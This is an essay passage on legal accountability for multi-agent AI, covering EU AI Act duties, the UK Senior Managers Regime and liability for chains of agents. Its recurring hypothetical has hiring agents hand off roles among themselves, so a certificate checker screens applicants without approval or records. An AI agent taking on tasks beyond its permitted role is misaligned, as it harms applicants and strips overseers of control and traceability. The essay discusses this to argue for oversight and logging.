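The law attaches duties to people and organisations. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. According to the German engineering association VDE, a deployer is a person, company, public body or other organisation that has authority over a system and uses it for more than private purposes. An AI agent is not a person or organisation, so naming one "compliance officer" gives it no legal duties. According to the European Commission, the Act has no separate category for agents, and its ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them.

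The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. According to Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that processes invoices is generally not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants is.

Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. The EU adopted a delay this year, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), reflects the delay.

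| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

If the chain fills its vacancy in 2028, it will probably count as a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who could read the rejections but not stop them would seem to lack that authority. The same article, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. The Act therefore requires capable people to oversee the agents but does not require the agents to keep fixed roles.

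Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's unofficial summary, *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. An applicant who learns after seven months why she was rejected might find the logs gone, unless another law or a contract requires the companies to keep them longer.

A change in an agent's role can alter a company's legal position. Suppose the third company's supplier sold it the agent only for checking certificates. The Act exempts some limited tasks in high-risk areas. Certificate checking might be exempt, but screening applicants is not. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with a provider's heavier duties. The third company could therefore take on those duties because of a handover arranged by two agents. It is unclear whether a temporary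 change made by agents would count as the company changing the system's intended purpose.

Nannini and colleagues note that legal scholars have found the Act's assumption that companies have fixed roles hard to apply when agents delegate work. They conclude that a high-risk system whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider could still allow roles to change by assessing a set of permitted changes in advance, having the software block any others and logging each change. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue for moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the part of a system that coordinates the agents. The software block on unapproved role changes would belong in that layer.

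Since August 2026, EU rules have required AI systems that interact with people to disclose that they are artificial. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act, even in multi-agent systems. If an agent interviewed the rejected applicant, she should at least know which company to ask first.

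### The Senior Managers Regime

The AI Act does not require companies to appoint an AI officer, but providers of high-risk systems must set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff. British financial regulation goes further by assigning responsibility to named people. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators struggled to hold senior bankers to account because so many decisions had passed through committees and shared chains of command. Britain responded to this form of the problem of many hands with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms.

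Regulators must approve each senior manager before they start the job. The firm writes a statement of each manager's responsibilities and keeps a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager, but must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Managers may delegate work if they choose a suitable person and oversee the result. When a manager leaves, the firm must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information needed for the job.

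Regulators have already applied the regime to a failure involving an outside supplier. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many could not use their accounts properly. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this supplier adequately. Because Abarca's duty was to manage the outsourcing, the regulator could fine him without finding the engineer behind each fault.

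An organisation could place the same structure above a changing team of agents. The hotel chain's head of recruitment would answer for the vacancy from start to finish, whichever agent was screening. Thompson considered it a distortion of responsibility to blame the person at the top automatically, and the reasonable-steps test avoids this. A head of recruitment who had limited the screener's permissions and required a check of the current criteria would have a defence if an agent still went wrong.

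The regime does not cover hotel chains, and its sanctions do not compensate victims. Regulators also need records of what a manager did to supervise the work, but these are mainly records of human decisions, which are fewer and easier to interpret than thousands of messages between agents.

### Who pays for a mistake along the chain

If the rejected applicant sues, a claim that depends on fault could be very hard to prove. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that current liability law assumes a single AI system with a known developer and user. American courts have several doctrines for harm with more than one contributor, but each is hard to apply to a chain of agents.

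- A manufacturer may be liable for a product assembled from other companies' parts, but the law assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. Nobody at the hotel chain chose the certificate checker as a screener.
- An employer can be liable for an employee's actions, but a court has to identify who authorised them. Here one company's agent passed the work to another's.
- Several wrongdoers can share liability, but a court needs evidence of what each contributed. If nobody recorded Monday's handover or Tuesday's update, it has little to go on.

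Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity traceable to its developer. These records would help but would not settle every case. Even with full logs, the automated methods researchers have tested often blame the wrong step. Reid and colleagues add that some harms have no decisive step, because they result from many individually reasonable actions.

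The applicant should not have to reconstruct the sequence of decisions that led to her rejection. If the law holds the hotel chain liable for the whole hiring system, she needs to show only that the system wrongly rejected her, not whether the agent responsible was a screener, a certificate checker or both.

Since January 2026, California's law AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But as Srinivasan points out, the law does not settle which company is liable when several companies' agents interact. The hotel chain could still blame the agency, and the agency could blame the checking company.

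Srinivasan proposes ways to close this gap. One is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise. Another is joint and several liability, under which a claimant can recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies. Joint liability could be harsh on a company that could not have seen the fault, and might discourage it from working with small suppliers that could not repay their share. It would also help little in an open environment if the claimant couldn't identify any of the companies.

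The reply is persuasive for compensation, because the chain chose to use agents and can negotiate with the other companies, while the applicant can do neither. The internal division of roles would still affect how the companies share the cost. Suppose a court awards her €20,000 under joint and several liability and the chain pays all of it. If records show that the agency received the new criteria and failed to forward them, a court might hold the agency 75 per cent responsible, and the chain could recover €15,000. Without those records the chain might recover nothing, so it has good reason to require them in the contract before the first application arrives.
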